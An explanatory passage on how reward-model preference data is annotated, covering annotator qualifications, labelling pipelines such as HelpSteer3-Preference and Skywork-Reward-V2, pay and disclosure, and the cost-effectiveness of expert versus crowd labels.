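Developers who publish their methods mostly look for qualified people and high agreement. For HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues used annotators from 77 countries and regions, recruited by the companies Scale AI and Translated. Annotators needed a relevant degree to judge science questions, software engineering experience to judge code, and fluency in any other language they judged. They wrote a short reason for each choice. They could search the internet but could not use language models.

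On the preference-strength scale, Scale AI's annotators most often chose the middle level, "better", while Translated's ratings clustered around a tie. Wang and colleagues suggest that the companies may have trained their annotators differently, or that the multilingual prompts were easier. A developer who treats strength ratings as measurements should therefore fit a separate scale for each supplier.

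*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) combines careful human work with a much larger amount of automatic labelling. The annotators follow written guidelines for each pair. They must use a search engine to check facts and have a language model run any code, but they make the final decision themselves. Language models then label further pairs, guided by similar examples that humans have already judged. The team ended up with 26 million pairs from a pool of 40 million. In the team's tests, both the selection and the number of pairs contributed to the results.

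The *Skywork-Reward-V2* procedure for finding new pairs resembles the rule of sending close pairs to sharp judges, but it aims to correct the reward model's ranking and doesn't try to match pairs to judges by sharpness. For each human-checked pair that the current reward model gets wrong, the procedure retrieves up to eight similar pairs for labelling. When the model is right, the procedure retrieves fewer, up to four at 60% confidence and only one at 90%.

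Pay is harder to find out. *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), a test set for reward models that handle images, paid experts $250 an hour through Surge AI. Three experts judged each item, and the majority decided the label. Majority voting suits a test set, which needs to record which response is better but not by how much. To raise agreement, the researchers told annotators to focus on major errors and omissions. *MM-RLHF* (2025) used more than 50 annotators, supported by eight research experts.

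The largest developers disclose less. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* quotes Anthropic's statement that the training data for Claude 4 included work by labelling services and paid contractors. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic states that workers on outside platforms help improve its models through "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". In that passage, which ConductAtlas' *Provision record* reproduces, Anthropic promises fair pay but doesn't give rates or explain how the platforms choose people.

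One practical argument for paying more is that, according to *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025), existing reward models already outperform non-expert raters in many cases, and only the best annotations can improve them further. In theory, a less accurate rater can still help. If a model is 90% sure which output is better, a label from a rater who is right 80% of the time adds 0.10 bits of information about which is better, and a perfect judge's label adds 0.47. At a tenth of the price, the less accurate rater provides more information for the money. But this holds only if the rater's errors are independent of the model's and training gives the rater's labels the right weight. If training treats every label as equally reliable, the rater's mistakes will override the model's correct judgments.

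None of these projects compares experts with crowd workers at equal cost. HelpSteer3-Preference doesn't provide a comparison either, because its specialists and general annotators judged different prompts. A fair trial would draw pairs from one pool and spend the same sum on each group, perhaps $10,000 for 1,000 expert labels and $10,000 for 10,000 crowd labels. It would train a reward model on each set and test whether the model ranks new pairs correctly and whether it predicts the size of the gaps between them, using judges' choices between gambles as an independent measure of size. If the experts had β = 8 and the crowd β = 2, with few slips and no shared bias, the crowd's labels should give an estimate of the scale about four times as precise.
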